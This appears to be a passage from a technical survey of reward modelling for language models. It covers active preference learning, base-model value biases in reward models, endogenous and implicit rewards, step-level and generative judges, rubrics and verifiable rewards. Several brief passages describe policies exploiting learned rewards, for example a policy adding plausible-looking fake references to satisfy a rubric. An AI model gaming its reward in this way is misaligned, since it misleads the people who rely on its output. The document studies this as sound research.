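Another classical tool helps to decide which comparisons to pay for. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$, and $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$ the probability that a person prefers the first. The Fisher information, which measures how much the comparisons reveal about the weights, is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

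With enough comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights are roughly normal, with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$. A comparison is therefore informative if the responses differ substantially and the answer is still uncertain. These conditions conflict. For example, if the reward has one feature with a weight of 1, a larger difference between the responses makes the answer more predictable.

| Difference in the feature | People choosing the better response | Information |
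|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The most informative comparison is one that 92% of people answer the same way. Comparing two nearly identical responses splits people evenly and provides almost no information. A comparison that virtually everyone answers the same way also provides little. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which offers little insight into either player's ability.

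With several features, the comparisons also have to cover different directions. Two comparisons that differ only in politeness leave the weight on accuracy unknown, however much they reveal about politeness. D-optimal design, a standard method from experimental statistics, therefore selects the comparisons that maximise the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. That determinant is zero in the politeness example. A larger determinant leaves a smaller volume of plausible weights. Sadigh and colleagues also chose their questions about driving to reduce this volume.

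Sun and van der Schaar credit this approach for language models to Shen and colleagues and to Feng and colleagues, both in 2025. Shen's group tested it with features from three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They scored these features with a small network that had three hidden layers. They used the output of the network's last hidden layer in the formula above and recalculated that output as the network learned.

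In each round, the program drew 500 prompts and 20,000 candidate comparisons, and one of eight selection rules chose 125 to 1,000 of the comparisons to label. Because checking every possible selection would take too long, the program calculated how much the determinant would fall if a given candidate counted slightly less, and kept the candidates with the largest effect.

Two versions of D-optimal design did best at ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and at picking the top one. Their results also varied less between runs than with rules that favored even splits or the largest predicted gaps. Using smaller batches and retraining more often improved results further, as did comparing responses to different prompts. Existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much human labelling the method would save.

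Shen and colleagues suspect that a method for linear models works here because the base model's features are already nearly linear in the reward. The method depends on those features being informative and assumes they stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change after each batch. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the base model frozen because changing features would undermine its bounds on the number of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

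Other designs select who answers as well as what to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects conversations and human teachers together. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) extends the approach to labels from both people and language models. In one of its simulations, learning the representation from $m$ earlier examples added an error proportional to $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of new examples. This error is therefore significant unless $m$ is much larger than $n$. Features written by hand avoid this source of error.

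### Love and freedom

Shen and colleagues also ask whether features that capture human values differ fundamentally from features suited to writing text. A reward model starts with features suited to writing text, and it inherits some of the base model's leanings through them.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, which introduced exhaustive token search. In this method, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten reward models, the choice of base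 model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

The 2026 study measured this difference with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". The researchers used ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, to score nouns from the lists as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for something like the best thing in the world, and half asked for the worst.

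For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply scored certain words higher in any context would not produce this reversal. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a random rank from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

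Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, communion words outnumbered agency words on average in both groups of models, but by less in the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second set of lists, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than the other family did on prompts about the best thing, and lower on prompts about the worst. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same way on both kinds of prompt. That could reflect a general tendency to score such words high or low as answers to any prompt, rather than what a model treats as good.

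These ten models alone can't show that the base model is responsible, because they also differ in size and their developers used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models before any reward training. They took a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, and ranked 82 nouns by each model's probability of giving them as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

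They also compared the models across the whole vocabulary. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, as DPO does, lets the log ratio of two models' probabilities serve as an implicit reward. Under mild conditions this works for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. Applied to Gemma and Llama, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log ratio has a practical fault. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability:

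$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under Gemma and Llama. The nonsense token now scores almost exactly 0. A word with a probability of 40% under Gemma and 10% under Llama scores −0.35. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure picked out all ten.

For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the original finding.

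### How much preference data it takes

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two small models with identical settings and data. The gap in how the reward models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start of training, narrowed early on, and then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model for words such as "families".

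Training on more comparisons reduced the remaining gap between Gemma and Llama, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. The researchers used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and found that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap. Stiennon and colleagues had collected about 65,000 for their summaries.

Two results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even more towards communion than those built on Gemma, and this gap persisted at 106,000 comparisons. Some publicly available reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too. Christian and colleagues' own training runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices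 and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain if all the weights were trained.

With one-word answers, researchers can find the highest-scoring answer with certainty, but the test is narrow. People mostly ask chatbots for longer answers, in which accuracy and clarity may affect the score far more than a leaning towards freedom or love. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, but even those are much shorter than a typical response.

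The study also trained no policies, so its claims about chatbot behaviour are predictions. In principle, the base model could affect a policy twice, through the reference model and through the reward model. Suppose the reference model answers "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and a reward model with the same base scores "Freedom" higher by $\ln 2$. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy answers "Freedom" four times as often as "Love". Malik and colleagues found that reward models work best with policies from the same family, so this combination is likely in practice.

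### Rewards without preference data

If a language model already has leanings before anyone collects comparisons, those leanings may be enough to serve as a reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained to predict text contains a usable reward, which they call endogenous.

Their argument treats the training text as demonstrations. One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a function whose resulting policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Next-token prediction has the same goal, so the numbers from which a language model computes its token probabilities already solve the problem. Converting them into a reward and adding it up over a response gives

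$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. For a given prompt, the reward therefore ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them.

This is mathematically sound, but likely text isn't necessarily good text. A popular misconception may be more probable than its correction. Length also matters, because every extra token lowers the total log probability. If each token has a probability of one half, a 10-token response has a log probability of −6.9 and a 20-token response −13.9. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) instead uses the average per token, which would be −0.69 for both.

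Li and colleagues derived a reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training and tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses.

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
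| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The endogenous reward matched two reward models trained on preferences, although it needs no training of its own. Its advantage was in chat, while it was weaker in maths and code and did no better than guessing on hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was derived from, had also been through instruction tuning, which may have included human preferences, so the result doesn't establish that pretraining alone provides a reward of this quality.

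Instructions can change what the model rewards. With a prompt describing academic preferences, its judgments matched 77% of the choices in an academic test set. With a prompt about entertainment, they matched only 30% of the same choices. A conventional reward model normally needs new training data to change this much. However, relying on instructions means that someone has to write the right ones.

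Li and colleagues also argue that a model can improve by training on its own endogenous reward. They prove that, if the expert is nearly optimal in the way their theory assumes, the upper bound on the model's shortfall grows with the square of response length under imitation, but only linearly after this training. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in any particular case.

Under this formula, without a KL penalty, a model gets the highest expected reward by always giving the most probable response. If it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, training makes it give the first every time. This helps when the most probable answer is right and hurts otherwise. As Li and colleagues point out, a second round would change nothing, because the model would already be giving its most probable response every time.

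In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compare the trained model only with the untrained one. This comparison is weak because even spurious rewards raised mathematics scores in studies cited by Sun and van der Schaar, apparently by teaching models a better format for their answers. Li and colleagues' example fits this explanation, since the untrained model drifted into nonsense and computer code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. They call their results initial and warn that a model could reward itself for its own errors and prejudices.

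Other researchers learn a reward from chosen demonstrations rather than from whatever text a model was trained on. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this kept a model's responses more varied than ordinary imitation did, while maintaining performance. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model and a policy together without using any comparisons, and reports gains over ordinary imitation. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), rewards recovered from two small language models identified toxic text with 84% and 89% accuracy. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) still use labelled comparisons, but only after a large stage of training on unlabelled data.

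### How well implicit rewards generalise

DPO's implicit reward is learned from comparisons, and in theory it can represent the same preferences as a separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether it works as well on new data. The two models fitted the training comparisons about equally well, but in five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend a separate reward model for labelling new responses in repeated rounds of DPO.

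*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines whether the form of the reward causes the gap in accuracy, and reports that known differences between DPO and RLHF don't explain it. A separate reward model computes its score from the base model's representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of the exact tokens in the response. Training that makes "the train leaves at noon" more likely may do little to raise the probability of "departure is at 12", even if the base model represents the two sentences similarly. If this explanation is right, an implicit reward makes poorer use of what pretraining provides.

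Lin and colleagues' result applies only indirectly to the endogenous reward, which uses a single model's probabilities and no training on comparisons. But the endogenous reward may have a similar weakness because, like the reward they studied, it depends on the exact wording of a response.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Classical reward learning also relied on assumptions from outside the data, but its designers usually had to state them. Abbeel and Ng listed their 15 driving features, so a reader can see that none of them is for changing lanes. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method required a stated prior, which a critic could object to before seeing any results.

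A base model acts like that prior. It favours some rewards at the start. More comparisons can weaken its influence, but much of it may remain after training, as it did with Qwen. Nobody at Google or Meta is known to have chosen love or freedom, and no document lists the other leanings the models may have. Researchers found this leaning because they asked a particular question and had a suitable list of words.

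Writing down the assumptions behind a reward did not guarantee a good one, because designers could still leave something important, such as a cat, off the feature list. A pretrained network probably represents cats, rugs and much else that no designer would have listed, which is why developers accept the biases that come with it.

Developers can compare base models before choosing one by using Christian and colleagues' weighted log ratio, which requires two language models and a prompt but no preference comparisons or training. Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes, but the results suggest that five reward models built on Llama may share a bias that averaging would not remove. Mixing base models might reduce that bias, though Christian and colleagues did not test this.

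## Written judgements, rubrics and automatic checks, 2023 to 2026

A standard reward model gives a whole response a single score without explaining it, so faulty steps and biases like the one towards "freedom" are hard to notice. Since 2022, researchers have trained reward models that score each step or write out their judgements. They have also returned to hand-written rewards, in the form of lists of criteria and automatic checks.

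### Scoring each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained two reward models that give a score after every step of a solution. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For the outcome-supervised model, every step of a training solution was labelled correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. For the process-supervised model, people marked the first step with a major mistake, such as a false statement. The steps before it were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. These labels covered 1,560 solutions with 9,856 steps.

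The outcome-supervised model is really a value function. If a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected return from a partial solution is

$$V_\pi(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = P_\pi(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far and $\pi$ is the policy that writes the rest. As with any value function, the score depends on the policy, which may or may not notice a slip and fix it. The process-supervised model's labels don't depend on who finishes the solution.

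| Method | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Training on the model's own solutions with correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then selection by the outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then selection by the process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning, outcome-supervised | 12.7% | 3.4% |
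| The same, plus reinforcement learning, process-supervised | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, a majority vote chose the answer. Rewarding only correct final answers produced many correct answers with faulty reasoning. Using either reward model removed most of these, and the results in the last four rows are too close to rank. The 3.4% in the fifth row, for example, would be 0% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model's scores agreed more closely with human labels for each step than with the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

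Later methods avoid paying annotators. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes two methods from 2024, OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, which estimate the quality of a step from the final answers it leads to. If a model finishes a partial solution eight times and gets the right answer six times, the step's estimated value is about 0.75. This is also an estimate of a value function, and the only human contribution is the reference answer.

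To score a whole solution, researchers often multiply the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did in 2023. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ contains no error, and

$$r(x,y) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad \log r(x,y) = \sum_t \log p_t$$

The score is the product of the step probabilities, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5 score 0.43. Its logarithm has the form of a classical return, with $\log p_t$ as the reward for each step. Like the endogenous reward, the score penalises length, so two steps at 0.95 score 0.90 and ten score 0.60.

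In Christiano and colleagues' method, people judged a clip and the network had to infer which moments deserved the credit, whereas Uesato's annotators located the mistake in a solution themselves. Locating the mistake provides more information per solution, but annotators have to understand the solution, and Uesato's had a reference solution to consult. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an agent searches files or browses websites, nobody may be able to tell whether an action was right until the task is over.

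Step scores are still learned, so a policy can exploit their errors. *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to rely on them naively as the main reward. Step scores also represent human preferences only loosely, because a label marking a step as correct doesn't record which of two correct solutions a person would rather read.

### Turning a verdict into a number

Generative reward models give their judgement as text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest design. A language model receives a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the reward. The model keeps its ordinary output layer and learns to predict "Yes" or "No" as the next token from solutions already labelled correct or incorrect.

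The judge can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. Different attempts may reason differently, so the reward is the average over $K$ of them:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

where $v_k$ is the reasoning in attempt $k$. Zhang and colleagues used 32 attempts. A standard reward model gains nothing from repetition, since it gives the same score every time.

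In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and a proposed solution gave the total as $8. A standard scorer gave this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge calculated the correct total of $16 and gave it 0.0015. When such a judge selected among solutions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. These judges learn from correctness labels rather than preferences.

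Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, built a judge for preferences. It reads two responses and answers with a token that stands for one of them. To turn its verdicts into a reward, they compare each response $y$ with a reference response $y_0$ and run the Bradley–Terry formula backwards:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$. The probability can also come from votes. If 24 of 32 attempts favour $y$, the reward is $\ln 3$, but if all 32 do, it is infinite, so a developer would have to cap it.

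The judge doesn't have to give each response a fixed score, so it can represent preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't, including circular ones. Mahan and colleagues count this as an advantage. But much of it is lost when the judgements are converted into rewards, because each reward measures only how well a response does against one reference response. If preferences are circular, a different reference response could reverse which of two responses gets the higher reward.

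Researchers trained judges from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 61,000 comparisons. On held-out comparisons of the same kind, the untrained model agreed with the labels 52% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. Standard reward models and judges trained to give only the verdict both reached 73% to 74%. Training the judge to imitate its own reasoning when that had led to the right verdict left agreement almost unchanged, at 67%. Training it with DPO to favour reasoning that led to right verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones raised agreement to 74%. On comparisons unlike the training data, however, the generative judges did better than standard reward models by 10% to 45%.

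*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed to handle one response, two or many. The model generates principles relevant to the prompt, critiques each response against them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. A program reads the scores from the text.

Good principles help a judge, but it may not come up with them unaided. On a set of hard chat comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o scored 76.1, 75.9 and 77.8 under the same three conditions. The last set of principles was selected using the correct answers, so the highest scores show what good principles could achieve, not what either judge can do alone.

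Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles and criticisms. It first learns to imitate judgements that gave the best response the highest score, excluding comparisons that it always gets right. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 if it scores the best response highest and −1 otherwise. The stored preferences identify the best response, so the judge learns whatever principles and criticisms lead to the right answer, and nobody has to supply examples of either.

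To score more finely, the judge repeats its assessment up to 32 times and adds up the scores. If it scores two responses 7 and 7 the first time and 8 and 6 the second, the totals are 15 and 13, which breaks the tie. Another reward model, an ordinary one that outputs a single number, learns to recognise sound judgements and guides how the scores are combined.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

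When a verdict has only two possible answers, a judge can easily get it right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' criticisms with those that people had written about the same responses. Among correct verdicts, the criticism was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. Some criticisms were false, and others picked on a trivial fault and missed the serious one. These percentages may be too high, because a sound criticism that the person hadn't made would also count as flawed. In mathematics, faulty reasoning rarely led to the right answer, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

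Wang and colleagues address this by rewarding the judge for its reasons as well as its verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, with a bonus if the judge's main points match those in a human's written criticism. GPT-5 mini decides whether they match. On 49 hand-checked examples, it assessed criticisms correctly 86% of the time when it could compare them with human ones, and 49% of the time when it couldn't. Judges trained with the bonus chose the better response more often than judges trained on verdicts alone. Because human criticisms are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the bonus for examples that lack them.

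The most useful kind of reasoning may depend on the question. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some judges to consider many principles briefly and others to solve the problem themselves before judging. After imitation training, the first group did better on matters of taste (69.3% against 65.9%) and the second on matters of fact (72.8% against 70.2%). After reinforcement learning, the two groups were level on taste at 71.0%, while the second group's lead on fact had grown to six points. Considering many principles therefore had a lasting advantage only when combined with the other kind of reasoning. Judges trained on both reached 72.6% on taste and 78.7% on fact.

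### Reasoning only when unsure

Generating hundreds of tokens of reasoning for every judgement takes a lot of computation over the course of training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train one model to judge either with or without written reasoning. The model first gives a verdict in a single token. If the two verdicts have similar probabilities and irrelevant tokens also have noticeable probability, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason before it decides.

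| Judge with 8 billion parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning every time | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, one number as output | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

The hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning, but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, where most questions are hard. The older design, shown in the last row, is still competitive. It beat the hybrid on two of the three tests with the same base model, but it was trained on 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 examples for the hybrid.

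### Accurate judges and the policies they train

These tests use fixed pairs of responses. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on such pairs with the quality of policies trained with those judges.

The study used creative writing, which cannot be checked automatically. A judge with 32 billion parameters learned from 21,000 pairs of stories, with Reddit votes showing which story in each pair was more popular. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the "gold" standard, much like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It relabelled about 22,000 pairs, and smaller judges learned from its labels. Answer-only judges learned to predict the verdict, while reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict. As in Mahan and colleagues' study, training judges to imitate their own successful reasoning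 barely helped, raising the accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 60.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of judge. Each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO updated the policy. The gold judge compared the resulting policies, and a Bradley–Terry fit converted its choices into Elo ratings. The table gives the best rating among policies trained with the answer-only judge minus the best among those trained with the reasoning judge.

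| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
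| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. The average difference is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for answer-only judges. In a separate test, an earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with an accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

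The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge is also a questionable standard. It is a learned model from the same family as all the others, and it is answer-only, so it may share biases with the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may drift back towards the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar text. They propose testing this by comparing the gold judge with its untrained version.

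A different, larger judge also compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only story in 42 pairs, which is consistent with no difference between the policies. No people rated the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, which most readers would consider a flaw.

Still, the result is a reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set. The flawed criticisms described above may help explain the result, though the study does not test this. Training rewarded only the verdict, so the reasoning may have fitted the Reddit stories without being reliable on the stories a policy later writes.

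The size of the judge had a clearer effect. Larger answer-only judges kept producing better 4-billion-parameter policies, even when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy.

### Whether rubrics are hand-chosen features

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for a judge to check. Teachers use rubrics to keep a general impression of an essay from colouring every part of the mark. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not yet gone through peer review, gives the usual way to combine the results:

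$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, often just 0 or 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Apart from the division, this is the reward of the robot with the rug.

Suppose somebody with a nut allergy asks for a quick dinner recipe, and the criteria are "contains no nuts" (weight 5), "takes under 30 minutes" (2) and "gives quantities" (1). A fast, precise recipe with almonds scores 3/8, and a slow, vague one without nuts scores 5/8. With equal weights, the almond recipe would score higher, 2/3 against 1/3. Many methods do use equal weights, because nobody has the data to set better ones. Others avoid a weighted sum, for example by giving a reward only if the response meets every criterion.

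Rubrics resemble hand-chosen features in that a reader can inspect the list, and a property missing from it adds nothing to the score. But the rug robot's designer also had to find a way to measure each feature, which limited her to things like position. A language model can judge whether a message is tactful or whether an argument addresses the objection. The criteria can also differ for every prompt, and a language model often writes them, as DeepSeek-GRM does with its principles, so the features are readable even though nobody chose them by hand.

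A policy can fool a learned judge of each criterion, as it can any other reward model. If the rubric asks for sources, the policy may learn to add references that look plausible. The survey warns that a fixed rubric becomes easier to exploit as the policy changes, and describes methods that write new criteria during training in response to the policy's behaviour. Earlier reward learning dealt with the same problem by asking people for new comparisons of the policy's recent behaviour. Writing new criteria during training also makes training more complicated and less stable.

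Some researchers put the whole rubric in the prompt and ask for one overall score. The survey cites an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues in which this worked better than adding up separate scores. With a single score, though, nobody can see how much each criterion counted, which removes part of the reason for having a rubric.

Whether a rubric represents human preferences depends on how it was made. An expert's rubric reflects what the expert thinks people should want, which may differ from what raters choose. Some methods extract criteria from pairs of responses with known preferences, or train the model that writes the rubric on human preference data. The resulting rubrics stay closer to people's choices.

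### Rewards from automatic checks

The reward does not have to be learned when a program can check the answer. A verifiable reward is typically 1 if a mathematical answer matches the reference or generated code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) this way on mathematics and code, with a further reward for putting the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can exploit such models in long training runs.

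This is a return to the specified rewards of classical reinforcement learning, like the thermostat's 1 for a temperature within range. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, and training shifts the policy towards the passing attempts. Subtracting the mean score makes a separate value network unnecessary. It would also remove the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model can add to all the scores for one prompt.

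When all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that repair software, where one failed attempt may have found the faulty file while another achieved nothing. The policy itself, rather than a person, compares pairs of its failed attempts, using a correct repair as a reference. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, then turns the verdicts into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one. For a model with 14 billion parameters, these bonuses and penalties raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

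The quality of the reward depends on the check. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, point out that a faulty program can pass a small set of tests and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. They used automatic checks to train a small judge to pick a correct solution from a list. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, single attempts were right 45% of the time. Selecting from eight attempts raised this to 49% with the untrained judge and 65% with the trained one, slightly above the 63% from taking the most common answer. In coding, where taking the most common answer isn't possible, training the judge raised accuracy only from 34.7% to 36.8%. They partly blame noisier checks for the smaller gain.

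*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends the approach to subjects where a correct answer can take many forms. A generative judge compares the response with a reference answer, and its confidence becomes the reward. The reward is therefore learned again, although comparing a response with a reference is easier than assessing it unaided.

A verifiable reward reflects human preferences only through people's choice of the problems and of the check that grades the answers. A correct program gets full marks even if no colleague could read it, just as the thermostat's reward did not include the gas bill.

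### Where developers still use human comparisons

Training DeepSeek-R1 required both kinds of reward. DeepSeek used reward models fitted to preferences for general requests, which have no answer to check. Mahan and colleagues note that Meta also used separate reward models, alongside DPO, for its 2024 Llama 3 models.

Research teams at two large Chinese developers were still training judges on human preferences in 2026. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, give role-play and social intelligence as examples of tasks that rule-based checks can't cover. Zhang and colleagues, whose project involved Tencent's Hunyuan team, rewarded their judge for matching human labels on chat, code, mathematics, safety and instruction following, including subjects where some answers can be checked automatically. These papers show what the developers' researchers are working on, but a technical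 report or system card (the document that comes with a new model) would be better evidence of how a released model was trained.

The Alibaba team's method also takes more human work than comparisons do, because someone has to identify what is wrong with each response and explain it.
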